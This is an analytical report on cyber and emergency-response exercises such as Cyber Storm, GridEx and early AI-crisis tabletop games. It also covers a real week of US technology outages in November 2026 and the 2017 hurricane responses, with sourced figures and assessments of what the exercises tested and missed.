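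Alerts and public messaging did improve. In 2006 players had to make sense of several alerts about one issue. In the 2022 exercise, seven agencies from five countries issued a single joint warning, and CISA held a conference call to explain it. A month later, American agencies issued a real joint warning about attackers able to take over industrial control systems. They might have managed this without the rehearsal, but it shows that the process works outside an exercise. After 2006 the department also added a public relations specialist to its coordination group, and in 2008 participants told GAO that dealings with the media had gone well overall.

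Problems with sensitive information and unclear roles recurred most persistently. Overall, incident handling improved less than the number of new groups and plans would suggest. In 2006 the government's plan for cyber incidents was an annex to its general emergency plan. By 2024 the government had a dedicated plan, first published in 2016, as well as a scoring system and a standing agency for cyber defence, yet many players still did not know what would happen after they reported an attack.

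### Did the government fail to learn?

The table seems to show that it did, but there are other ways to get the same pattern.

The organisers write the reports, and they have reasons both to play down problems and to find enough faults to justify the expense. The 2006 report said participants had largely met the challenges, and Day (2006), in *DHS Releases Report On Cyber Storm Exercise*, complained that it played down many of the problems. But Andy Purdy, who ran DHS's cyber division, argued that perfect results would have meant a badly designed test (Hines, 2006, *Simulated IT Attacks Reveal Response Flaws*). An exercise designed to push people past their limits will always produce failures. Findings that embarrass the organiser's own agency, such as CISA's failure to follow up on reports in 2024, deserve more trust than praise for "lasting results" in an announcement.

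A more serious problem is that the exercises had no consistent measure of performance. The reports draw on observers' notes, questionnaires and discussions after play, and they state results in words. In 2006 players treated "most" incidents separately, and in 2022 they were "often" unaware of the wider scope. Readers can't tell from these descriptions whether responders got better at linking incidents, or by how much. A few numbers recorded the same way each time would have shown this, such as the hours until someone in government first linked two incidents, or the share of victims that had heard of the common cause by the second day.

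New participants could also explain part of the repetition. Cyber Storm has grown from 500 participants to about 2,000, and the organisers keep adding industries. Water systems were new in 2022, and food and agriculture received its first real emphasis in 2024. Newcomers will make beginners' mistakes however well the veterans have learned. But they can't explain all of the repetition, because the 2022 exercise also had a record number of returning organisations, and federal agencies have taken part every time. The trouble with releasing classified information arises inside those agencies, so its return is better evidence of a failure to learn than a food company's uncertainty about whom to call. Even here the comparison is imperfect, because the coordination group that confused people in 2008 was a different body from the one that confused them in 2024.

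Some failures to escalate may also reflect the length of the exercises, which last about three days. In 2022, industry groups did not have the time they normally would to work on problems internally before widening the discussion. Real campaigns can unfold over months, which gives responders longer to notice a pattern and attackers longer to exploit it.

In one respect, the exercises make it easier to link incidents than it would be in reality. Participants have good reason to suspect that every strange event that week belongs to the same plot, yet players in 2006 still missed the links. In a real crisis, the team would be looking for the pattern among the ordinary thefts, outages and false alarms that arrive every week.

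None of the scenarios described here appears to have included unrelated incidents as decoys, so a player who declared on the first morning, without evidence, that everything was connected would have been right each time. An exercise with only one campaign can therefore test whether players miss a common cause, but not whether they assume one that doesn't exist. If a faulty update and a criminal gang each disabled ten hospitals in the same week, wrongly assuming a common cause could send every investigator after the gang while the update kept spreading.

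## What did exercises for power grids, banks and several countries at once add?

In the 2006 Cyber Storm exercise, players received the scenario by email and phone, and the organisers mostly left out physical damage. An attack on an electricity grid can cut off phone service and damage equipment, so utilities rehearse for both. Their main exercise is GridEx, which the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) runs every two years for the United States and Canada. E-ISAC shares security warnings among utilities and is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid.

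### Two exercises in one

GridEx begins with two days of distributed play. According to SANS, a security training organisation, utility staff stay at their workplaces, receive injects in sequence, and simulate the messages they would send inside and outside the company. This is a functional exercise by FEMA's definitions. E-ISAC writes the overall story, and local planners use its materials to design their own exercises, according to ASIS International (2024), an association of security professionals. An invitation-only tabletop exercise follows, in which industry executives and government officials discuss the policy questions the scenario raises.

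The local version can be elaborate. Minnkota, a power cooperative serving parts of North Dakota and Minnesota, started planning in January for an exercise in November and brought in specialists to rewrite E-ISAC's injects for its own equipment (Fladhammer, 2025, *Controlled chaos*). Players therefore face believable problems at places they know, but two utilities in the same exercise face different events, which makes their performance hard to compare.

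### GridEx VIII: malware, drones and chainsaws

The eighth GridEx took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with the tabletop on the 20th. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). Gas, water and telecommunications companies joined the utilities (Kovacs, 2025, *Over 370 Organizations Take Part in GridEx VIII Grid Security Exercise*).

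In the GridEx VIII scenario, a hostile state called Crimsonia released two pieces of malware, spread false stories and coordinated physical threats across the country. The scenario also involved the football World Cup that North America was due to host the next summer. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) also lists drones and military threats. At Minnkota, more than 100 players dealt with computer intrusions, interrupted supplies and attackers who took chainsaws to power equipment, as real attackers have done. Events overlapped while the players' communications began to fail. A communications specialist from one of the member cooperatives said it was challenging to keep up with several scenarios at once.

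The executives' tabletop centred on attacks by several drones on a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a separate transformer station. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NERC*, the attacks led to extensive load shedding, in which operators deliberately cut off some customers to stop the whole grid from collapsing.

The organisers scripted the phone failures and chainsaw attacks, so these are not evidence of weakness in the real grid. The useful findings are the problems they did not script, and NERC's report of 2 March 2026 contains two that are relevant to simultaneous incidents.

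The power grid exercise showed that utilities did not know what they were allowed to do about drones. Participants described a "variety of guidance" from different government agencies on which laws apply and which detection equipment is legal, Utility Dive reported. American aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so utilities hesitate to bring one down in flight. NERC's spokeswoman said they can act only once the drone is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to work with industry to identify legal technology and to explain what help they would give during an attack.

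NERC also recommended that reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council improve their communication so that they can keep coordinating in a large emergency, according to ThreatBeat. Reliability coordinators oversee the grid across a whole region and can direct the utilities in it. The council consists of utility chief executives who deal with the federal government on the industry's behalf. The coordinators would know which lines were down, while the chief executives would be advising the officials who decide where help goes. If the two groups lose touch, those officials may set priorities using information that is several hours old.

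In Minnkota's earlier exercises, players would say they were calling the county's emergency managers but not make the call. In 2025 they made it, and the county's staff were in the building. Exercises that rely on imaginary calls will overstate how many organisations can get help at the same time, because an imaginary call always reaches someone who isn't busy with another utility's emergency.

### What GridEx VII had already found

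The 2023 exercise put more emphasis on operators losing information about the grid. Daily Energy Insider reported that more than 15,000 people took part in distributed play and executives from 75 organisations joined the tabletop. In the tabletop scenario, dormant malware activated in the software that gives grid operators data from power stations and transmission lines. Further cyberattacks made the usual channels harder to use. Physical and cyber attacks on substations in Texas and Louisiana then threatened important natural gas hubs. Gas fuels many power stations, and some gas equipment needs electricity, so the attacks could start failures that cascade between the gas and power systems.

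The executives made recommendations on three matters, the first of which was backup for voice and data links. Replacing every link between control centres would be among the costliest measures, so the report suggested a fallback that carries only the data operators need to run the grid reliably. Planners for other emergencies could do the same, because deciding beforehand which few facts must get through is much cheaper than duplicating a whole network.

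The executives also wanted better arrangements for running the grid when electricity markets stop working for a long time. In much of North America, a market selects which power stations run, largely by price. If attackers corrupt the market's data, operators have to choose the stations in some other way, and the owners need to know that somebody will pay them. If the market is down only briefly, disputes over payment can be settled later, but after several weeks some owners might be unable to buy fuel.

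Finally, they asked for closer coordination between the federal governments and industry in a large crisis. The drone finding two years later was an example of the same problem, since utilities still wanted to know what support the government would provide.

### What became of the recommendations

| Recommendation after GridEx VII | What followed |
|---|---|
| Bring in more Canadian organisations | More took part in 2025 |
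| Make the exercise easier for small utilities | E-ISAC added two simpler formats, and 70% more small and medium utilities took part |
| Create a satellite phone directory for the chief executives' council | In spring 2024, E-ISAC was to study platforms and costs |
| Strengthen the backup for the reliability coordinators' hotline | In spring 2024, NERC said it would do so |
| Secure voice and data links between control centres | Cost was an obstacle, and the report suggested a limited fallback |
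| Improve coordination between government and industry | In 2026 NERC again asked for clarity on government support, this time against drones |

E-ISAC completed the changes it could make by itself. Manny Cancel, who then led it, said in 2024 that the recommendations "require resources, they require funding". GridEx VIII aimed in part to document the current state of communications technology and find where it needed strengthening. That suggests the industry had not finished the work by late 2025, although careful operators would keep checking their backups even if it had.

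GridEx has attracted more small utilities, but some of them may not be rehearsing concurrent incidents. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025) describes the new "GridEx-in-a-Box", which offers two short scenarios, one about physical security and one about cyber security. Utilities pick the injects that suit them. This is a sensible way for a tiny utility to start, but one that plays only the cyber scenario rehearses a single kind of emergency. Graham notes that the exercise also helps utilities meet a rule requiring them to test their incident response plans at least every 15 months. A utility could satisfy that rule for years without practising for a substation break-in and a computer attack on the same day. The industry's practice at handling simultaneous incidents has therefore grown by less than the 48% rise in participation suggests.

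GridEx changed the industry more substantially by leading to a new source of surge capacity, which few exercises have done. American utilities have long sent repair crews to one another after storms. According to ASIS International, an earlier GridEx gave the industry the idea of extending this mutual aid to cyberattacks. Security Magazine reports that participants in the fifth GridEx activated the resulting Cyber Mutual Assistance Program to share information and resources.

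### Shared suppliers and separate governments

Banks also have reason to rehearse together, because when one bank fails to send a payment, another does not receive it. SIFMA, the trade association of the American securities industry, runs a series of exercises called Quantum Dawn. The 2023 edition simulated an outage at a supplier that many financial firms depend on.

In such a crisis the common cause is plain from the start, unlike in Cyber Storm. The difficulty comes from everyone dealing with the same supplier. Suppose that 200 firms disconnect from it for safety, and each wants a half-hour call with the supplier's engineers before reconnecting. The calls would take 100 hours of the engineers' time while they were still making repairs. A single half-hour briefing could replace the calls, but only if the firms had agreed beforehand on what evidence would satisfy them. An AI company whose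 model failed would face the same demand on its engineers' time.

Cyber Europe, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds the problem of coordinating separate governments. In June 2024, national cybersecurity agencies from across Europe rehearsed responding to attacks on energy infrastructure during a dispute with a fictional foreign state. No national agency can tell another country's agency which victim to help first. Public warnings can also cause trouble, since a country that has finished its repairs may want to publish details of a flaw that its neighbour's utilities have not yet fixed. The scenarios of both exercises indicate what their organisers wanted to test, not how well the players did.

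### Attacks that stop short of war

In GridEx, the fictional adversary Crimsonia attacked with malware and saboteurs at once. In two recent American simulations, a state wanted to disrupt civilian life without starting a war.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, ran a tabletop exercise with government and private participants. It was a response to intrusions into American infrastructure by two Chinese groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. The fictional attacker did not need to hide its identity, and its only instruction was to stay below obvious thresholds for war. Responders facing an openly hostile state would know who was behind the incidents, but they would still have to work out which failures the campaign had caused and which were ordinary breakdowns.

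After the exercise, the Center recommended revising how organisations share information about cyber threats, increasing national capacity to respond while reassessing policy on offensive operations, harmonising security rules, and addressing the risk of relying on too few technology suppliers. The last recommendation addresses the common causes of correlated incidents, which faster information sharing cannot remove. However, the exercise is modest evidence for any of these recommendations. One of the organisers' stated aims was "documenting that resilience requires a continuous feedback loop" among customers, suppliers and governments, so they had reached at least one conclusion before the exercise began. The Center also acknowledged that the exercise was not designed to answer some questions.

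*Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October 2026 on an exercise about a cyber conflict over Taiwan. The exercise's organisers said that Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without setting off open military conflict. In such a campaign, Taiwan might ask for help from the same specialists who protect American utilities, and an attacker could time its attacks to force a choice between the two. Because the country would not be at war, the government might have no clear moment to switch to emergency arrangements.

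### When the communication channels fail

Participants in the sixth GridEx, in 2021, agreed that losing communications "would essentially halt the grid restoration process", according to Utility Dive. After a blackout, operators restart power stations and reconnect customers step by step, keeping supply and demand in balance. To do this, people at power stations, substations and control centres have to talk to one another. But phone networks also need electricity, and their backup batteries and generator fuel eventually run out, so a long blackout can cut off the communications needed to end it.

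An exercise that measures how well people share information assumes that they can send it at all. In GridEx VIII, utilities were asked to examine their communications in four layers (primary, alternate, contingency and emergency). Two layers can fail together if they depend on the same thing, such as an office phone system and a video-call service that run over one internet connection. Exercise control can test for this by cutting the shared connection and seeing which layers still work.

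A directory of satellite phones avoids some of those shared connections, but it can still fail if batteries run flat, staff change jobs, or the person who knows how to use the phone is on holiday. An unannounced monthly call to every number would reveal most of these problems with little effort. Exercise control would also need a separate channel to the players, for safety and so that nobody mistakes a simulated silence for a real one.

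### When the helpers are victims too

Mutual aid among utilities, like the ambulances sent to Mississippi after Hurricane Katrina, depends on helpers whom the emergency has spared.

Suppose four neighbouring utilities each have four specialists to spare and promise them to the other three. Each utility's plan then lists 12 outside helpers, which adds up to 48 across the four plans, although there are only 16 specialists. If one utility is attacked, it receives all 12. If two are attacked, the other two can send eight people between them, or four to each. If all four are attacked, none of them sends help.

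| Utilities under attack | Outside helpers each victim receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | 0 |

The first row shows the case each utility would rehearse alone. As the number of victims grows, the available help shrinks much faster. Activating the Cyber Mutual Assistance Program in GridEx V showed that utilities knew how to request and send help. Whether they would have had enough people for a widespread attack depends on how many utilities asked at once and whether the specialists sent to them were already needed elsewhere.

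Distributed play can hide this problem. If local planners write their own injects, two of them could have the same four specialists arrive at different utilities at 2 p.m., and both utilities would record a success. Central exercise control has to keep one list of real people and strike off each name as a utility claims it. Utilities would also need to agree on a rule for who gets the last team, perhaps favouring the site whose failure would cut off the most hospitals.

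### When the rules disagree

The drone scenario exposed a legal problem that better information would not solve. A utility could detect the drones, warn its neighbours and tell the government within minutes, and still have no lawful way to stop them. If four agencies have each issued their own guidance, the utility's lawyers have to compare all four during the attack. If several sites are attacked at once, utilities may reach different conclusions, and an attacker would benefit from the most cautious conclusion.

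A defence act signed in December 2025, a month after the exercise, created a framework for state and local police to detect, track and stop credible drone threats, according to an executive at Fortem Technologies, which sells airspace security. That may help a utility with one site under attack and a police team nearby. If ten sites in five counties were attacked, the police would have to decide which to protect, and few police forces know which substation matters most to the grid. Reliability coordinators do know, so an exercise could test whether the police can contact them in time.

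NERC addressed its recommendation to both the American and Canadian governments because their grids are connected. If the two countries allow different responses, a utility with equipment on both sides of the border may need two plans for the same attack. Players cannot resolve this conflict during an exercise, but they can record which rule stopped them, when, and at how many sites, so that officials who can change the rule have specific evidence to work from.

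## What happened when real failures came close together?

Exercise control knows from the start whether the incidents in its scenario share a cause. When nine American companies and agencies suffered technology failures between 12 and 17 November 2026, nobody knew this at the start. Officials, customers and reporters had to guess whether the failures were connected while new ones kept occurring.

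### Thursday and Friday

Microsoft's email service failed first, on Thursday 12 November. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) describes disruption in more than 70 countries. Courts postponed cases, and Britain's National Pharmacy Association warned that prescriptions might take longer.

Microsoft's preliminary review put the outage at 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Several faults combined. In July the company had deployed software with a hidden defect on its gateways, the machines that pass users' requests to its services. In November a failover in Teams, its chat and meeting service, moved extra traffic onto a gateway that also handled email. A separate problem had already disabled nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity. At the worst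 point, more than 80% of its servers stopped responding.

On Friday at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had a technical problem, according to its question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Its telecommunications network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. This destabilised 17 of the 22 centres that guide planes between airports, and the FAA halted departures nationwide as a precaution. *FAA Ground Stop* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the halt lasted more than four hours. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day but said the halt did not cause all of them.

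The contractor L3Harris had been replacing old copper lines with fibre. Investigators first identified two possible sources, a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas where L3Harris was installing a new router. By 1 December the company was blaming incompatible routers (ABC News, *FAA leader to face Congress*, 2026). That day, eighteen days after the halt, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House subcommittee that a contractor had accidentally set it off while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026).

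Two more companies had trouble that Friday. Workday, whose software handles payroll and timekeeping for many employers, has a disaster-recovery site for use when its main systems fail. Services at that site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases and left the data inconsistent, so Workday put one of its production systems into maintenance for all the customers on it. Anthropic reported elevated errors in its chatbot, its coding tool and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. Hochstein (2026), whose blog post *Incidents in the news* collects the operators' accounts, found no public explanation of Anthropic's failure.

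A backup arrangement helped cause both the Microsoft and Workday failures. Exercises usually treat switching to the backup as the correct answer, but doing so in a scenario modelled on either failure would make things worse.

The effects of the Friday failures also overlapped for longer than the faults lasted. Microsoft said its outage ended at 11:10 a.m., more than four hours before the FAA's trouble began, but its status page still showed repairs under way that evening. Airlines cancelled more than 1,400 flights on Sunday because planes and crews were still in the wrong places. Whether incidents overlap depends on how long recovery takes as well as on when the faults occur.

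### Monday and Tuesday

On Monday 16 November, an outage at United Airlines lasted about an hour and a half and delayed departures. Pilots lost the apps they used for messages and for the aircraft's final weight. United gave no technical cause in its public statements.

The same day, a software bug in JPMorgan Chase's own hardware delayed payments, including transfers through Zelle, a payment service that many banks share. The bank said processing returned to normal later on Monday. U.S. Bank said its systems were unaffected but that payments involving another institution might be late. One fault could therefore have appeared as outages at several banks, and a response team that counted complaints by bank would have overestimated the number of incidents. But some of the other banks' trouble may have had a separate cause, as Bank of America's chief executive later suggested.

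News emerged on Tuesday that NSANet, the network National Security Agency staff use to exchange classified information, was down. The NSA called the problem a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important capabilities still worked. The disruption lasted three days (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*), and on Friday a recorded message told staff that conditions were normal "with exceptions".

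Apple services including iCloud, the App Store and Apple Pay also failed on Tuesday. Apple blamed an internal update, which it did not describe, and marked the problems as resolved by 6 p.m. Customers of the hotel company Marriott had trouble signing in to its website and app, and Marriott gave no cause.

### Coincidence, attack or shared practice

By Tuesday evening, three explanations fitted the news. The failures might have been a coincidence, or a hostile state or criminal group might have caused them, or many organisations might have been changing their systems in the same hurried way, so that more of the changes went wrong.

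The symptoms did not show whether the cause was a fault or an attack, because a badly configured router and attackers trying to overwhelm a network can both cause a flood of connection attempts. The FBI and the equipment makers Cisco and Juniper helped to test the routers over the weekend, according to Kite (2026), in *FAA ground stop*.

It is hard to tell whether these outages were a coincidence without knowing how many are normal. If the country averages two outages this newsworthy every six days, and they occur independently, the chance of nine or more in that time is about 1 in 4,200. If it averages five, the chance is about 1 in 15, which is unremarkable. No official body appears to publish this average. The flight halt also gave national reporters a reason to cover failures they might otherwise have ignored, such as Marriott's sign-in trouble, which may have raised the count.

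On 18 November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told the House Homeland Security Committee that the failures were separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told the committee he was "98% confident" that hacking by adversaries had nothing to do with them, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*.

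Mullin's figure makes sense for the week as a whole. If it had applied to each of the nine failures independently, there would have been about a one in six chance that at least one was an attack. Clayton's claim was narrower and easier to defend, since one of the nine could be an ordinary break-in without the nine being a campaign.

A real attack did take place that week, although it was not one of the nine. On 16 November an intruder exploited a flaw in the sign-up process of Optimizely, which makes tools for testing websites, and put malicious code into some customers' projects. The company said the attack affected fewer than 5% of customers and that it removed the code the same day. An analyst looking for a hostile campaign could easily have taken this as confirmation, while one who had already put everything down to faulty maintenance might have missed it.

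### The evidence for rushed patches

On the day of the hearing, a more specific explanation was circulating. Three people familiar with the talks told the Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that the outages came from rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found. Stanciuc (2026) relayed the report in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* and noted that The Next Web had not verified it.

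The explanation holds for a given outage only if somebody changed the system, the change was a security fix, AI had found the flaw, and haste made the fix go wrong. An operator that blames "an internal update" has confirmed only that somebody changed the system.

The NSA outage has the best evidence. Clayton said in a television interview that after security patches to PHP, a very widely used programming language, some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected". Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, also linked botched patches to the NSA outage and to the bank outages. The NSA outage was an AI-enabled incident rather than an ordinary maintenance failure only if AI found the PHP flaws, which none of the operators has publicly confirmed.

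The fact-checking site Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the central claim misleading and two implied claims unproven, arguing that explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted the central claim. That argument is fair for the FAA, whose contractor was installing new equipment, but weak for the NSA. Patching is a kind of routine maintenance, so the agency's statement and Clayton's can both be true.

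On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, gave a similar explanation, attributing the banks' recent glitches to real-time AI security patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan is well placed to know what happened at his own bank, which had disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 staff in patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. But banks have reason to prefer this explanation, since haste in closing security holes sounds better than carelessness, and his account cannot establish what went wrong at JPMorgan.

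| Failure | Cause the operator gave | Documented link to security patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Old defect, exposed when traffic moved | None |
| FAA | Trouble with newly installed routers | None |
| Workday | Fault at its disaster-recovery site | None |
| Anthropic | No cause given | None |
| United | No cause given | None |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in its own hardware | Disputed: Warner's office and Moynihan blamed patches for bank outages in general |
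| NSA | Scheduled maintenance | Yes, from the director of national intelligence |
| Apple | Internal update | None; Apple did not describe the update |
| Marriott | No cause given | None |

One well-established case out of nine does not support a single cause for the whole week, but it does not rule out shared practice. Faster patching can make outages cluster even if no two organisations install the same faulty fix. Suppose one fix in a thousand breaks something customers notice. An organisation that applies 100 fixes a month has about a 10% chance of such a failure each month. At 1,100 fixes, roughly the number Microsoft released in November, the chance is about 67%. If thousands of organisations make that change in the same autumn, the country will have more outages linked only by the pressure to patch.

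Like Cisco's researchers, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, expects the surge to pass. He told Forlini the outages were like closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

### Decisions that could not wait

The explanations mattered on the Monday and Tuesday because they called for opposite actions. A bank should have patched faster if it believed an attacker was moving through the country, but paused patches and tested more if it believed rushed patches were causing the failures. A general freeze on patches would have been dangerous if attackers were at work, since they often use a flaw within two days of seeing public exploit code for it.

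The FAA took a step that made sense under any of the explanations. By 17 November it had paused installation of the new Juniper routers, according to Associated Press' *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026). If the routers were at fault, the pause prevented another halt, and if an attacker was responsible, the FAA lost little by waiting, though the old equipment stayed in service longer. An exercise could reward players for finding this kind of narrow, reversible action, which is more useful in the first hours than a correct guess about the cause.

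The public had to judge from headlines that went well beyond the evidence. On 17 November Fortune ran a headline saying that the White House was starting to admit that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". The next day it published Forlini's article, which said that officials had ruled out a coordinated attack. The headline *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) presented claims from the Washington Sun's unnamed sources as an admission, although the article itself was more careful.

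The public could also draw conclusions from what officials did. On the Saturday, with travellers still stuck at airports, Mullin flew to a college football game in Louisiana. He told the committee that cancelling the trip after the airspace reopened might have suggested that officials did not trust it. Stranded passengers could as easily have concluded from the trip that the government was not taking their trouble seriously.

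### Who ran the federal response

Mullin told the committee that "the whole of government went to work," according to Gooding (2026) in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*. He said that every cabinet member with jurisdiction took part and that controllers landed more than 4,000 planes without an incident after the halt began. That is a good result for aviation safety, but in this statement Mullin did not name a lead agency or explain who would have set priorities if two failures had needed the same experts.

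In the Cyber Storm exercises, that job belonged to CISA and, for the most serious incidents, to a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. In November CISA was poorly placed to do it, because it had had no Senate-confirmed leader since early 2025 and had lost staff in that year's cuts. Officials who believed the failures were unrelated also had little reason to form a coordination group, so their early judgement about the cause partly determined how much coordination there would be.

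On 19 November, two days after the last of the nine failures began and before the NSA's network was back to normal, news broke that Sean Cairncross was out as national cyber director. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over the role, whose office coordinates cyber policy across the federal government. The outages may not have been the reason for the change, since two White House officials told Axios that the new chief of staff had pushed Cairncross out for lacking cyber credentials (Hanson, 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*).

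The flight halt has received the most scrutiny. A House subcommittee questioned Bedford on 1 December, and a Senate committee heard from the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, the next day. Duffy said the department should watch its contractors more closely, according to Associated Press' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reported that the department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. Microsoft has promised a final review of its outage.

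These inquiries will probably explain the individual failures well. But an inspector general studying a router contractor has no reason to ask what JPMorgan changed that weekend, or whether all nine operators made more changes than usual. To answer those questions, one body would need to collect the same few facts from each operator: what it changed in the days before, why, who or what found the flaw if there was one, and how much testing it skipped.

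### Three hurricanes in 26 days

The November failures mostly needed different specialists. The engineers who could repair Microsoft's gateway could not have helped the FAA, so the nine incidents barely competed for help. In 2017, the responses to three hurricanes relied on the same federal staff and warehouses, though the cause was clear to everyone.

Hurricane Harvey struck Texas on 25 August 2017. Irma hit the US Virgin Islands on 6 September and Florida on 10 September. Maria reached Puerto Rico on 20 September, 26 days after Harvey. FEMA assessed its performance in its *2017 Hurricane Season After-Action Report* (2018), and GAO reviewed the response in *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018).

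By the time Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, FEMA had sent out more than 80% of the emergency supplies in its warehouse there to respond to Hurricane Irma, mostly in the US Virgin Islands. No cots or tarpaulins remained. Staff were also scarce. FEMA divides its disaster workforce into 23 groups by speciality, such as logistics. GAO found in *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2020) that 18 of these groups had a quarter or less of their people available when Maria struck. Many of the available staff declined to go, some because they were exhausted.

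FEMA filled posts by moving staff from the earlier disasters and borrowing thousands of employees from other federal agencies. But when deployments peaked in October, 54% of staff were serving in roles for which FEMA had not rated them as qualified. A headcount would not have shown this, so an exercise that lets players request "50 more people" needs to specify what those people can do.

Sending the supplies to the Virgin Islands was reasonable. People there needed them, and Maria had not yet formed when Irma passed. It is hard to decide how much to hold back for an emergency that may not come. Suppose planners think there is a 20% chance of another disaster before they can restock. Holding back the last pallet makes sense only if it would do more than five times as much good in the second disaster as in the first. Most of the stock would not meet that threshold, but a few items that are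 slow to replace might.

Timing was only part of the reason the response to Maria went worse than the responses in Texas and Florida. GAO also pointed to the islands' distance from the mainland, their limited preparation for so strong a storm, and the loss of power and communications, which left FEMA doing work that local governments normally do. If Maria had come first, it would still have been the hardest of the three, but FEMA would have had more supplies in its warehouse and rested staff. FEMA also concluded that its leaders could have made better use of information they already had about the islands' weaknesses, including the findings of earlier exercises.

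## What have exercises about AI crises tested so far?

During the November failures, officials had only days to decide whether AI was involved. American agencies had first rehearsed an AI emergency with private companies more than two years earlier. Governments, research institutes and AI companies have held many exercises about AI since then, but most of those described publicly were discussions lasting half a day or less.

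### One compromised AI system, and a playbook

CISA ran the first exercise in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts spent four hours talking through a cybersecurity incident in an AI-enabled system and working out what information they would share and with whom. Participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, the FBI and the National Security Agency. A second exercise later that year brought in companies that ran essential services and were building AI into their operations.

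Players in the second exercise tested a draft playbook for how companies and government should work together on AI security incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims of both exercises, which include examining how companies deal with a "multistage AI incident". One team can follow an intruder through the stages of a single incident, but it would have to choose which incident to follow if several separate ones happened at once.

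CISA published the playbook in January 2025, about two weeks after its target date, though its web page on the exercises still describes the playbook as forthcoming. The playbook explains what companies can voluntarily share about attacks on AI systems and what CISA may do with the information. Sharing has since become less attractive. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies that share from some legal risks, but CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026) notes that Congress has been renewing it for short periods. Uncertainty about whether the protection will continue gives company lawyers a reason to advise against sharing.

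### How a "Day After" exercise works

RAND, an American research organisation, used its "Day After" method for studies of nuclear proliferation before applying it to attacks on information systems. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes that later series, whose players came from the national security agencies and from the telecommunications and computer industries. RAND now uses a two-hour version for crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people often define as AI that can match humans at every intellectual task. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, set out how it works:

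1. Each of the ten to 16 players takes a seat on the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. Nobody has to prepare.
2. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players ask questions.
3. The players discuss their aims and options and recommend a course of action to the president.
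4. The story jumps forward, usually for the worse. The players receive a second briefing and advise again.
5. The players look back and judge their first advice. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.
6. Analysts go through the notes and list the judgements on which decisions depended, the capabilities that players wanted, and the plans they lacked.

RAND's "Day After" AGI games need few enough people and hours to be run repeatedly. In October 2025 Girven, a RAND researcher, reported 52 sessions in a year, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. That averages 13 or 14 people per session if each lasted two hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. When several groups face the same scenario, analysts can see which disagreements come from the problem and which from the people in the room.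 Cyber Storm's organisers can't make this comparison because each exercise uses a new scenario.

But the method produces lists of what players thought and wanted, and does not measure how well they responded. The players also have no staff to direct and no queue of victims to work through.

### Three European governments and one dangerous model

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that simulated an AI-enabled crime wave. RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, on the exercises. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the cabinet.

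The scenario concerned FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Its developer had the government's public support and funding. In the first turn, the cabinet had some power over the developer and could, for instance, press it to restrict access. In the second turn, a competitor's equally capable open-weight model appeared, with few safeguards. Anyone could download it, so pressure on the first developer no longer solved the problem.

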